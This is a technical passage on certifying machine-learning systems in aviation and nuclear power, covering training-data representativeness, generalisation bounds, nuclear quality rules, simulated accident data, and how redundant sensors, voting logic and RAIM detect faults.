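A data set can cover the operational design domain (ODD) and still contain the wrong proportions. If 40 percent of landings at an airport take place at night but only 1 percent of the images do, the test score mostly measures daytime performance. EASA asks whether the data follow the right distribution, and suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. It also advises choosing the test in advance, so that applicants don't pick a test because their data pass it.

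The chi-squared test compares the number of data points observed in each bin, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A large total means that the data differ from the expected distribution by more than chance would explain. But the same mismatch adds more to the total in a larger data set. With 100 bins, a perfectly representative sample scores about 99 on average, and the usual test rejects anything above about 123. A trivial mismatch might add 4 points with 10,000 rows, and the data would usually pass. With 1.97 million rows, the same mismatch would add about 790 points, and the data would fail.

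Stefani and colleagues encountered this in the VerticalCAS data. The test rejected even the values for time to closest approach, which were almost perfectly uniform, as they should have been. Collins Aerospace and EASA had found a related problem in their 2023 study of a model that predicts remaining useful life, where the test could reject data that looked right on a graph.

The DLR researchers turned to measures of how large the mismatch is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the intended share of data in each bin, P, with the observed share, Q:

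D = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

The score is zero when the two distributions match, and the researchers set the failure threshold at 0.5. Relative altitude failed with a score of 1.04, although the data occupied about 90 percent of its bins. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target distribution was much wider.

Their other measure, Cramér's V, is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of data points. It appeared to give altitude a much better result, 0.17, which they rate "good". But the published values are not quite consistent. For time to closest approach they report V = 0.0013, which implies a chi-squared total of no more than 3.3. That would easily pass the chi-squared test, yet they report that these data failed it. An extra division by √99, or about 10, in the calculation of V would explain the discrepancy. Undoing it would raise the altitude figure to about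 1.7, far above their failure limit of 0.4, and the altitude data would then fail on both measures.

Either verdict depends on the target distribution. The researchers recommend deriving it from real flights. If flight data isn't available, they recommend simulations, then physical reasoning, then expert judgement. For this demonstration they used expert judgement and assumed that relative altitude follows a bell curve. With a narrower curve, data that failed could have passed.

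Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a dangerous combination occurs once in a million encounters, a representative set of a million contains about one example of it, which is too few for training or testing. Adding a thousand examples provides enough, but makes the combination about a thousand times more common in the set than in use. Engineers can resolve the conflict by testing each condition separately and then weighting the results by how often the condition occurs in use, consistent with Pai's definition of failure probability.

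### What the MLEAP project found

EASA expected more practical methods from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a European research project on data quality, generalisation and robustness. According to EASA, the project concluded that engineers must assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods rather than a single test, and that this usually takes extensive expert work.

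The project's 2023 interim report offered several tools. Principal component analysis compresses data with many parameters into a two- or three-dimensional plot, where engineers look for clusters and empty areas. A graph-based method finds which combinations of features account for a quarter, half or three-quarters of the data. An entropy-based method looks for regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them. A similarity analysis compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets.

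These tools help experts find gaps but cannot show that none remain. A two-dimensional plot can look full even when the data lacks combinations involving variables the plot leaves out. EASA also expects complete data to fill the plot evenly, whereas representative data should be densest where flights are most common, so the same plot cannot be ideal for both.

### How much a test score proves

All these checks are meant to predict how the model will perform on new inputs. Under Objective LM-04, the applicant should provide a generalisation bound, which is a limit on the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. The bound holds with a stated confidence, because any sample could be unrepresentative by chance.

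The classic bound depends on the model's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples for which some setting of the weights can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A model with a high VC dimension can memorise more, so its performance on the training data proves less. With n training examples and a probability δ that the bound fails,

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

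For a VC dimension of one million, ten million examples and 95 percent confidence, the first term is 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3.0 million, and the second is only 3. Dividing their sum by ten million gives 0.30, and the square root of that is about 0.55. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of its training examples could therefore be wrong on as many as 56 percent of inputs in service, which is worse than chance for a yes-or-no question. Such a bound is useless for certification. Lowering the 0.55 to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples.

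EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large. It points instead to bounds based on testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the gap between measured and true error to √[ln(2/δ) / 2m] for m independent tests. With 10,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most 0.014.

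That is a large improvement, but it is still far from aviation's strictest targets. If a model makes no mistakes in m independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 faultless tests, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. The tests must all represent real use, and near-identical frames from one flight don't count as separate tests. These numbers support EASA's decision to limit how critical the first applications may be.

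### Objections from industry and pilots

The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, considers current certification largely suitable for models that stop learning before they enter service, and wants new rules only where they are needed. An industry representative quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

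EASA has already accepted part of this argument. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that EASA's guidelines and the draft industry standard reuse existing aviation standards as far as possible and add new processes where development depends on data. Verifying behaviour also requires a defined ODD and a representative, independent test set, so most of the data rules still apply.

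The objection is stronger against the rules for training data, because if a model passes a sound test, it is fair to ask why a regulator should care how it learned. The best answer is that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so regulators need other evidence. A traceable training set also helps investigators find the cause of a failure. But EASA's objectives do not quantify how much confidence good training data add to a good test result.

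Applicants also lack numerical targets. Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA asks for the "necessary level" of completeness without defining it, and they set their own thresholds for representativeness. MLEAP's findings could justify the lack of fixed targets, since a limit that suits altitude data may make no sense for images. Until there is more experience, however, two applicants with similar systems could face different demands.

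The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA addresses this concern by limiting how critical the systems' functions can be, forbidding learning in service and requiring explanations that operators can use. The association also wants developers to use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent. If crews at some airlines refuse, the data could become less representative, because the remaining flights may come from different routes, aircraft and weather.

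### Where the rules stand

No binding European rule yet sets out these data requirements for aviation in detail. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Machine learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Data-driven AI, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed specifications, published November 2025 |
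| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds other AI techniques and Level 3 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of aircraft and ground systems with machine learning | Draft; publication target 31 December 2026 |

The NPA responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA has to carry over into aviation. The NPA sets out a general framework, and a second NPA will amend the rules for particular fields such as aircraft design or air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second NPA was due in 2026, but EASA (2026) did not include it in a list of recent work presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

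Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) also includes Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The largest change for data may concern ready-made models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft allows them, including large language models, within strict limits on criticality and after careful performance evaluation. An applicant who buys such a model usually cannot trace its training data to the source, so the applicant's case has to rely more on the evaluation.

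The industry's own standard has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it jointly, and it will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. Companion reports with supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

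The delay also matters in the United States, because the FAA plans to rely on industry standards where it can. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from AI that continues to learn, and proposes to introduce the technology gradually, starting where the risk is lower. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. Yet at the end of September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts of any kind. For now, American applicants have to agree on their evidence with the FAA for each project, as Collins Aerospace did for its altitude adviser.

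## Nuclear quality rules and the data behind a model

The United States has no nuclear equivalent of EASA's objectives for training data. If a model performed a safety function in an American reactor, its developers would have to follow Appendix B, a set of general quality-assurance rules that the NRC's predecessor issued in 1970. Those rules deal mainly with physical equipment, but they cover every activity that affects a safety-related function, which would include collecting data for the model and training it.

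### Appendix B

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists 18 criteria in Appendix B, four of which apply most directly to data. For each, the last column of the table gives a plausible equivalent for a training set, which is an interpretation and not an NRC rule.

| Criterion | Requirement | Equivalent for a training set |
|---|---|---|
| III, design control | People who did not produce the design check it, and later changes go through the same control | Reviewers outside the development team check the data, and check again after any relabelling |
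| VII, purchased items | The plant evaluates suppliers and holds documents, before installation or use, showing which requirements the item meets | The plant holds evidence of the data's origin and quality before training begins |
| XII, measuring and test equipment | Staff calibrate and adjust measuring devices at set intervals | Each recorded reading leads back to a calibration record |
| XVII, records | Test records identify who recorded the data, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable and what staff did about any deficiency | Each label leads back to the person or program that assigned it |

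Under Criterion III, reviewers can check a design by examining it, by repeating a calculation with a different or simpler method, or by testing. If they rely on testing, they must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. A test set drawn only from uneventful months of operation would not meet that standard.

Criterion XII covers the devices that staff use for checking, such as the reference gauge they use to calibrate a pressure transmitter. If the gauge reads 0.1 MPa high, so will every transmitter that staff adjust to match it. The training data will then contain a bias that nobody can find by comparing the transmitters with one another.

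Appendix B also has rules for work that is impossible or impractical to judge by inspecting the finished product. The plant must monitor the methods, equipment and people instead, and only qualified staff using qualified procedures may carry out special processes such as welding. Training a neural network presents a similar problem, because nobody can tell from the weights whether it went well, and EASA's learning assurance rests on similar reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because engineers have learned which welding procedures produce strong welds by cutting open samples for decades, and they have no comparable experience linking a training method to a network's error rate in an accident.

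### Buying a model or a data set

A plant owner may delegate quality work to contractors but remains responsible for it. The NRC acknowledges in its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that many suppliers outside the industry do not know Appendix B. A plant can still use their products through commercial-grade dedication, a procedure for accepting an ordinary commercial item for safety use.

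Engineers first work out what the item must do for safety and how it could fail. They then choose its critical characteristics, the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. For an electrical relay, these might include the voltage at which it closes, how fast it closes and whether it works during an earthquake. The buyer or a third party verifies them by inspection, test or analysis after delivery. If that is not enough, the buyer can survey the supplier's quality controls, watch the item being made or study its performance history. A relay that passes counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

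A data set could go through the same steps. Suppose a plant buys 50,000 labelled ultrasonic images of welds to train a model that finds cracks. The critical characteristics might be the accuracy of the labels, the settings of the ultrasonic equipment, and the range of weld types and crack sizes. The plant's own inspectors could relabel a random sample of 3,000 images. If they found no mistakes, that would be enough to show an error rate below about one in a thousand.

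That check would miss any crack that both groups of inspectors overlook. To find those, someone has to cut open some of the welds and compare the cracks inside with the labels. The plant also learns little from the sample about types of crack that the set lacks, so it has to compare the set's range with its own welds.

Dedicating a ready-made model would be harder. A buyer can judge a batch of relays by testing a few because the same production line made them all, but a model's correct answer to one input is weaker evidence of how it will handle a very different one. To survey the supplier, the buyer would need access to the training data, which providers of large models often withhold. Performance history from other customers helps only if their inputs were similar. The plant would also need a fixed copy of the model, since a supplier that updates the model on its own servers has in effect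 replaced the item the plant accepted. Dedication therefore looks workable for a small model with a narrow task and an open supplier, but much less so for a large language model reached over the internet.

The NRC's July proposal would add Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. It draws on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers, and includes requirements for software used in digital equipment and in design and analysis. Only applicants building another copy of an existing plant could use it. The NRC might then no longer need to oversee their suppliers. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

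The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC on safety, broadly supports the change. But its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) points out that the software requirement for digital control systems covers only safety functions under design-basis conditions, the conditions engineers design the plant for. The requirement would not cover control systems that matter to safety but are not formally safety-related. Because the industry is introducing AI cautiously, an early model is more likely to be used in such a system than in the one that shuts the reactor down.

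### What regulators have said about data for AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under its disclaimer, the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, so no applicant can claim approval by following it.

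The regulators want developers to specify the data and its structure at the design stage, and to curate and validate it throughout the system's life. They also distinguish two ways a model can go out of date. In data drift, the training data no longer represents the plant's current data, as might happen after the owner raises the reactor's power. In model drift, the model no longer represents the physical process. For example, if deposits build up in a heat exchanger, the relation between flow and temperature changes, and a model that learned the old relation will be wrong even at familiar flows. Retraining can correct either problem but may introduce new biases.

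One example shows a gap in rules that apply only to safety-related functions. An AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the safety systems have to act more often than they should. Appendix B might not apply to such a model, although poor data in it would put more demand on equipment that Appendix B does cover.

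The three regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is true for a model that diagnoses accidents, because engineers have too little experience to estimate the quantities in Pai's formula, but they can estimate them for some narrow tasks, such as reading airport signs. The regulators' solution is to rely on the surrounding system, for example by using conventional equipment to limit the model's outputs, so good data alone would not qualify a model for a safety role.

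The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI, which does not represent a consensus of its member states, has a chapter on data that covers sources, fitness for use, management, permissions and sharing. Permissions and sharing matter because a single plant has few faults of any one kind. Pooling operators' records gives a model more examples to learn from, but someone then has to account for differences between plants in sensors, settings and naming.

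The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to assess whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The assessment, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), by an NRC data scientist, summarises the results. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, in areas such as software for critical applications, special computations and periodic testing. It recommended new guidance on data quality, and on testing and documentation that cover rare events.

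An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred options such as a general guide on AI, interim guidance for staff or a handbook for reviewers, and was least keen on new regulations, reliance on industry standards or doing nothing. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell when a case is complete.

The NRC's public position is more relaxed. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page, reviewed in November 2026, describes the NRC's framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where clarification may help. Both descriptions can be true, since a rule that requires design verification applies to a model even if it doesn't specify how much data is enough. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term covers the same technologies as "AI" and does not imply a system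 more capable than people.

British regulation relies more on goals than on detailed rules. An operator has to argue in its safety case that it has controlled the risks, and a model's data would be part of that argument. In the joint paper, ONR and the other two regulators expect applicants to start from existing nuclear standards, identify where these don't fit AI and explain how they will manage the remaining risk. If one regulator accepts a system, the others may still assess it themselves.

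Regulators, plant operators and technologists built a mock safety case for a model that detects anomalies in live plant data, in an exercise run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they suggested independent verification of the data, traceability and audits, and tight limits to keep the model within the conditions it was trained on. They still found it difficult to justify the model technically.

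### Learning accidents from simulators

Serious accidents are too rare to supply training data. Under the NRC's draft guidance, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes it, an event belongs in the design basis if it starts at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. At that minimum rate, the world's roughly 400 power reactors would together have one such event about every 25 years, and collecting a hundred examples would take about 2,500 years. Developers therefore train models on simulated accidents, and the models learn any errors in the simulation.

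Provenance for a simulated accident has to cover the program as well as its output. The record must include the version of the simulation code, the plant description engineers gave it, the starting conditions, every optional setting and any later processing. It must also include evidence that the code is fit for this use. In simulation, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations match reality. Specialists usually validate accident codes against experiments in test rigs, many of them smaller than a reactor and heated by electricity.

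A code approved for safety analysis can still produce poor training data. For design-basis events, the draft guidance calls for traditional conservative methods, which deliberately make the accident look worse than engineers expect. This is sensible for checking whether the reactor would survive, but a model trained to recognise accidents from these simulations will learn pressures and temperatures that a real accident would not produce. It needs best-estimate simulations, which aim for the most realistic result and state the uncertainty. Simulators for training operators have a different weakness, because they must run in real time and may simplify the physics to do so.

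The July proposal would also let plants make some changes to their analysis methods without prior NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for verification, validation and measuring uncertainty. If a plant changed its code in this way, a model trained on results from the old version would still reflect that version. Someone would have to rerun a sample of the accident simulations with the new code and decide whether the model needed retraining.

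### A worked example: estimating the size of a pipe break

Suppose developers want a model that estimates the size of a break in a pipe carrying water into the reactor. Such a break causes a loss-of-coolant accident, and its size affects how quickly the crew must act. The developers simulate 2,000 accidents with different break sizes and reactor powers. Labelling is easy because they chose the size of each break. They hold back 400 complete accidents for testing.

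At first, while the water is still well below its boiling point, the flow through the break is roughly

flow = C · A · √[2ρ(p − pₛ)],

where A is the area of the break, ρ is the density of the water, p is the pressure in the pipe and pₛ is the pressure at which water of that temperature boils. The discharge coefficient, C, corrects for the shape of the opening. Take water at 290 °C and 15.5 MPa, with a density of about 745 kg per cubic metre and a boiling pressure of about 7.4 MPa. If C is 1, a break of 10 square centimetres loses about 110 kg of water per second.

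Suppose the simulation uses a coefficient of 1, but a real break with rough edges has a coefficient of 0.8. A real 10 cm² break then loses only 88 kg per second, the same as a simulated 8 cm² break. The pressure falls at the rate the model learned for 8 cm², so its estimate of the break size is 20 percent too small. The 400 test accidents do not reveal this error, because the same code produced them with the same coefficient. A complete provenance record would reveal it only if a reviewer noticed the coefficient and questioned it.

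The developers can reduce the risk by varying the coefficient between runs, say from 0.7 to 1.1. The same loss of 88 kg per second could then come from any break between about 7.3 and 11.4 cm². The model's estimate becomes less precise, but the range includes the true size. Another check, in line with Criterion III, is to simulate some of the accidents again with a different code. This works only if the second code does not use the same formula and coefficient for the flow.

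The simulated readings also need realistic sensor errors. A code calculates an exact pressure at every step, but a real transmitter adds noise, delay and drift. If two break sizes produce pressures only 0.02 MPa apart after ten seconds, a model can learn to tell them apart in simulation, but it will fail with transmitters accurate only to 0.1 MPa. The plant's calibration records show how large the added errors should be.

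The developers then test the model on ten years of recordings from a real reactor, during which no break occurred. The model reports none. With 95 percent confidence, this puts the rate of false alarms in similar operation below about 0.3 per year. The test does not show whether the model would recognise a real break, since a program that always answered "no break" would get the same result.

Some recordings are more informative, such as those of a relief valve opening for a known time. The plant then lost a known amount of coolant, so the developers can compare the recorded fall in pressure with the simulated one. Test rigs provide measurements of real breaks, but developers cannot simply feed readings from a smaller rig to a model trained on a full-size reactor. They could instead simulate the rig, train a second model on those simulations and test it on the rig's measurements. Success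 would support their method and their code, but they would still not have tested the plant's model on a real accident.

### How nuclear and aviation practice differ

Aviation has much more specific rules for data than nuclear power does. Nuclear engineers have to derive their own equivalents of EASA's data objectives from general rules on design, purchasing and records, which leaves more to the judgement of individual reviewers.

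Supplier oversight also differs between aviation and nuclear power. The FAA audits a navigation-database supplier and issues a letter that the supplier's customers can rely on. Under Appendix B, the plant owner must assess suppliers, and the NRC also carries out inspections. If several plants bought the same training set, each plant's owner would still be responsible for accepting it. This duplicates work, but it also forces each owner to consider whether the data suit its own reactor.

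Appendix B requires someone other than the original designer to check that a design is adequate, so faithfully copying a value from an official source would not be enough. This is stricter than the rule for navigation-data suppliers, who can pass on a state's official coordinates without validating them, and the difference would have mattered at Kathmandu.

Aviation and nuclear power differ most in their access to real test data. In aviation, synthetic test data mainly cover extreme conditions. For a model that diagnoses reactor accidents, nearly every case that matters is extreme, so validation of the simulation code has to provide most of the evidence that real test data provide in aviation.

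## How redundant sensors check one another

Provenance records show where a stored reading came from, but a flight computer or reactor protection system must also determine, within a fraction of a second, whether the latest reading is fit to use. The usual method is redundancy, which means measuring the same quantity through more than one channel and comparing the results. Before comparing them, software can reject some readings by checking each channel on its own.

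### Checks on one channel

A range check rejects impossible values, and a rate check rejects values that change too quickly. An angle-of-attack vane, a small device on the aircraft's nose, measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If its reading jumps from 4.1 to 21.0 degrees between two samples 0.05 seconds apart, the new value passes the range check, because an aircraft near a stall can reach a high angle. It fails the rate check, because the angle would have to change by about 340 degrees per second. If the vane then sticks at 21.0, every later sample passes both checks, so the software has to keep a record of the jump.

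Many instruments also send a validity flag with each reading, but the flag covers only faults that the instrument can detect in itself. If a bird bends an angle-of-attack vane, the electronics may still work and mark a wrong angle as valid.

Computers can detect a frozen channel from its time stamps. *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) describes NASA software for a helicopter with four independent control computers. One version rejected a channel if its clock had not advanced for about a second, or if its time differed from the time of the last output by more than 0.2 seconds.

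### Comparing two channels and choosing among three

If one vane reads 4.1 degrees and another reads 21.0, the difference reveals a fault but not which vane has it. The comparison also needs a tolerance, because healthy sensors rarely agree exactly. When the angle is changing at 10 degrees per second, two perfect vanes sampled 0.05 seconds apart will differ by half a degree.

With three vanes, software can use the middle reading. Readings of 4.1, 4.3 and 21.0 degrees average 9.8, but the middle reading is 4.3. If the faulty vane's reading rose to 40 degrees, the average would rise to 16.1 and the middle reading would stay the same. The method fails after a second fault in the same direction, since the middle of 4.1, 19.0 and 21.0 is 19.0. The software therefore has to identify the first faulty vane and exclude its readings before another vane fails.

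Davis injected six kinds of fault into simulated control signals to compare five programs that check redundant channels against one another. The simplest program used middle-value selection and rejected a channel if its average difference from the others stayed above 4 percent of the signal's amplitude for 20 samples, or one second. With 1 percent noise, all five programs caught at least 95 percent of the channels stuck at zero, but the middle-value program caught only 73.7 percent of those that drifted steadily. None of the five reliably caught a constant offset, with detection rates between 35 and 88 percent. Each figure averages only ten short runs, so small differences between programs mean little.

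Three of the programs used each channel's recent trend to estimate all the signals for the same moment, which removes differences caused only by timing. They detected 91 to 94 percent of all the faults, compared with 74 percent for the middle-value program. But they also extrapolated the noise, which made their output worse. Davis suggested using extrapolation to find faults and middle-value selection to choose the output. All five programs stopped after two failures, because the signals don't show which of two remaining channels is right.

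### Voting to shut down a reactor

A reactor protection system can vote on an action instead of choosing a value. Each channel votes for a shutdown, or trip, if its own reading crosses a limit. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two reactors planned in Texas, describes four redundant divisions of sensors and trip logic. Under two-out-of-four voting, any two channels can trip the reactor.

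Suppose each channel has a 0.001 chance of missing a real emergency. A two-out-of-four system misses the emergency only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to pick three channels from four, so the probability is about 4 × 0.001³, or 4 in a billion. The table also uses a 0.001 chance that each channel calls for a needless trip over some period, and treats all failures as independent.

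| Channels needed to trip | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One of two | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two of two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| One of three | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Two of four | 4 in a billion | 6 in a million |

The effect of a failed channel depends on which way it fails. In *RPS PZR Pressure Channel Failure*, an exam question for reactor operators, three pressure transmitters read a normal 2,235 pounds per square inch and the fourth has failed to zero. The failed channel is already signaling a low-pressure trip, so a low-pressure signal from any one of the other three would now shut the reactor down. A high-pressure trip would need signals from two of the other three, because the failed channel could never signal high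 pressure.

Staff face a similar choice when they test a channel. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), some plants put the channel into its tripped state, which leaves one-out-of-three voting. Many now bypass it instead, which leaves two-out-of-three voting. In the table, bypassing makes a missed emergency 750 times more likely. The NRC still allows it for a limited time because the added risk to the plant is very small. Failures with a shared cause help explain why the added risk is so small.

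### When one cause disables several channels

Suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, such as a wrong calibration procedure. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the probability that one channel fails, the probability that the two-out-of-four trip fails is roughly

4[(1 − β)p]³ + βp = 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ + 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The result is about 5 failures in 100,000 demands, more than 12,000 times the earlier figure. A fifth channel would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Bypassing a channel for testing raises the total only from 5.0 to about 5.3 in 100,000.

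The result depends almost entirely on β, and good data on it are scarce. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. Among 1,746 process transmitters, it found 112 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, 32 of them in common-cause events. It recommended a β of 15 percent for transmitters, below the raw share of 29 percent but well above the 6 percent in an earlier handbook. At 15 percent, the trip in the example would fail 1.5 times in 10,000 demands. The number of common-cause events varied greatly between installations, so an average may not suit any particular plant.

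The beta factor in this example assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. US nuclear risk models often use alpha factors instead, which account for how many components fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines αₖ as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. Suppose there are 100 failure events in groups of four components, and one component fails in 95 events, two fail in 3 events, three fail in 1 event and all four fail in 1 event. Then α₃ and α₄ are both 0.01, and only the 2 events with three or more failures would disable a two-out-of-four trip.

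Recorded common-cause events at US nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues point out that this leaves analysts with less and less data for their estimates. The tables in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) cover pumps, valves, circuit breakers and generators, but have no separate entry for sensors or transmitters.

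Software makes past experience even less useful. The NRC explains that engineers could usually expect common-cause failures in analogue protection systems to develop slowly, through corrosion or wear, but cannot assume this for systems containing software.

The main defence against faults that redundant sensors share is diversity, such as measuring different quantities. A break in a reactor's coolant pipe lowers the coolant pressure and raises the pressure in the containment building, so designers can use either change to trigger an automatic shutdown. If each set of sensors missed the break 5 times in 100,000 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only 2.5 times in a billion. Shared parts can undo much of this benefit. According to the NRC's *Issue 115*, Westinghouse's solid-state protection system measures diverse quantities, but its analogue channels all use comparators,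 the circuits that test a reading against its limit. A design fault in the comparators could affect channels that measure different quantities.

### Checking a sensor against physics

Identical sensors can agree and still be wrong, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out. Analytical redundancy avoids relying on agreement alone by calculating what a sensor should read from other measurements. For an aircraft flying with its wings level in still air, the angle of attack is approximately

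α = θ − arcsin(w / V),

where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon, w is the vertical speed and V is the speed along the flight path. With the nose 7.0 degrees up, a climb of 7.6 metres per second and a speed of 150, the calculated angle is 4.1 degrees. The residual, meaning the measured value minus the calculated one, is 0.2 degrees for a vane that reads 4.3 and 16.9 for one that reads 21.0.

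Engineers compare a residual with the errors they expect. An updraught of 2.6 metres per second would change the true angle by about a degree, and the formula would not account for it. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 degree for the calculated angle and 0.5 degrees for the vane. If their errors are independent, the variance of the residual is 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12 degrees. The residuals are then 0.2 and 15.1 standard deviations, so a threshold of three standard deviations rejects only the second vane.

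Several residuals together can identify the source of a fault, because each uses different measurements. The table combines the vane check with two others. One compares measured airspeed with satellite-derived speed and the last known wind. The other uses the lift equation, which relates airspeed and angle of attack to the aircraft's weight in level flight.

| Fault | Vane check | Airspeed check | Lift check |
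|---|---|---|---|
| Vane is wrong | Large | Small | Large |
| Airspeed is wrong | Small | Large | Large |
| Crew entered the wrong weight | Small | Small | Large |
| Horizontal wind has changed | Small | Large | Small |

These patterns hold only if the measurements are independent. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a faulty vane on a 737 can also corrupt airspeed and altitude data. A calculation using corrected airspeed would include part of the fault it was meant to find, so the table assumes uncorrected airspeed.

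A Kalman filter, a program that continually updates an estimate from new measurements, can apply the same test at every step. The filter predicts the next reading, and the difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation, ν. If the prediction has variance P and the sensor has variance R, the test quantity is

ν² / (P + R).

A limit of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations. When a reading passes, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction P / (P + R) of the innovation, which is 80 percent with the variances above, so a gradual error is hard to catch. If the vane is the filter's only source for the angle and drifts by 0.01 degrees per sample, the estimate follows it and the innovation settles at about 0.0125 degrees. At 20 samples per second, the error reaches 5 degrees in 25 seconds without failing the test.

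### False alarms and missed faults

If errors follow a bell curve, a healthy vane's error exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27 percent of tests. At 20 tests per second, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about 194 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to five reduces them to about one a day but also misses more faults. For example, if a vane reads 4.5 degrees too high, an error of about four standard deviations, a single test misses the fault 16 percent of the time with a threshold of three and 84 percent of the time with a threshold of five.

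Engineers can instead keep the lower threshold and reject a vane only after it fails several tests in a row. An updraught that lasts a few seconds affects three consecutive tests, so the probability of three false alarms in a row is higher than the roughly 2 in 100 million it would be if the tests were independent. Waiting also lets the aircraft use bad data for longer. False alarms are still harmful, because rejecting a healthy vane on an aircraft with two leaves only one.

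### Satellite navigation and RAIM

A satellite-navigation receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate its position, because it must find three coordinates and the error in its own clock. With more than four, it can check whether the measured distances are consistent, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that five satellites may be enough to detect a large error and six to identify the faulty satellite.

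Any four satellites give an exact solution, even if one of them is faulty. With five, the receiver can detect that the different groups of four disagree, but it can't identify which group is right. With six, it can leave out one satellite at a time. If a single satellite is faulty, only the group of five that excludes it will be consistent.

One common test adds the squares of the distance residuals, each divided by the expected standard deviation σ:

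T = Σ (rᵢ / σ)².

With six satellites and no fault, the probability that T exceeds a limit t is e^(−t/2), if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A limit of 23 therefore gives about one false alarm in 100,000 tests. If σ is 5 metres, the combined residual must exceed about 24 metres to raise an alarm.

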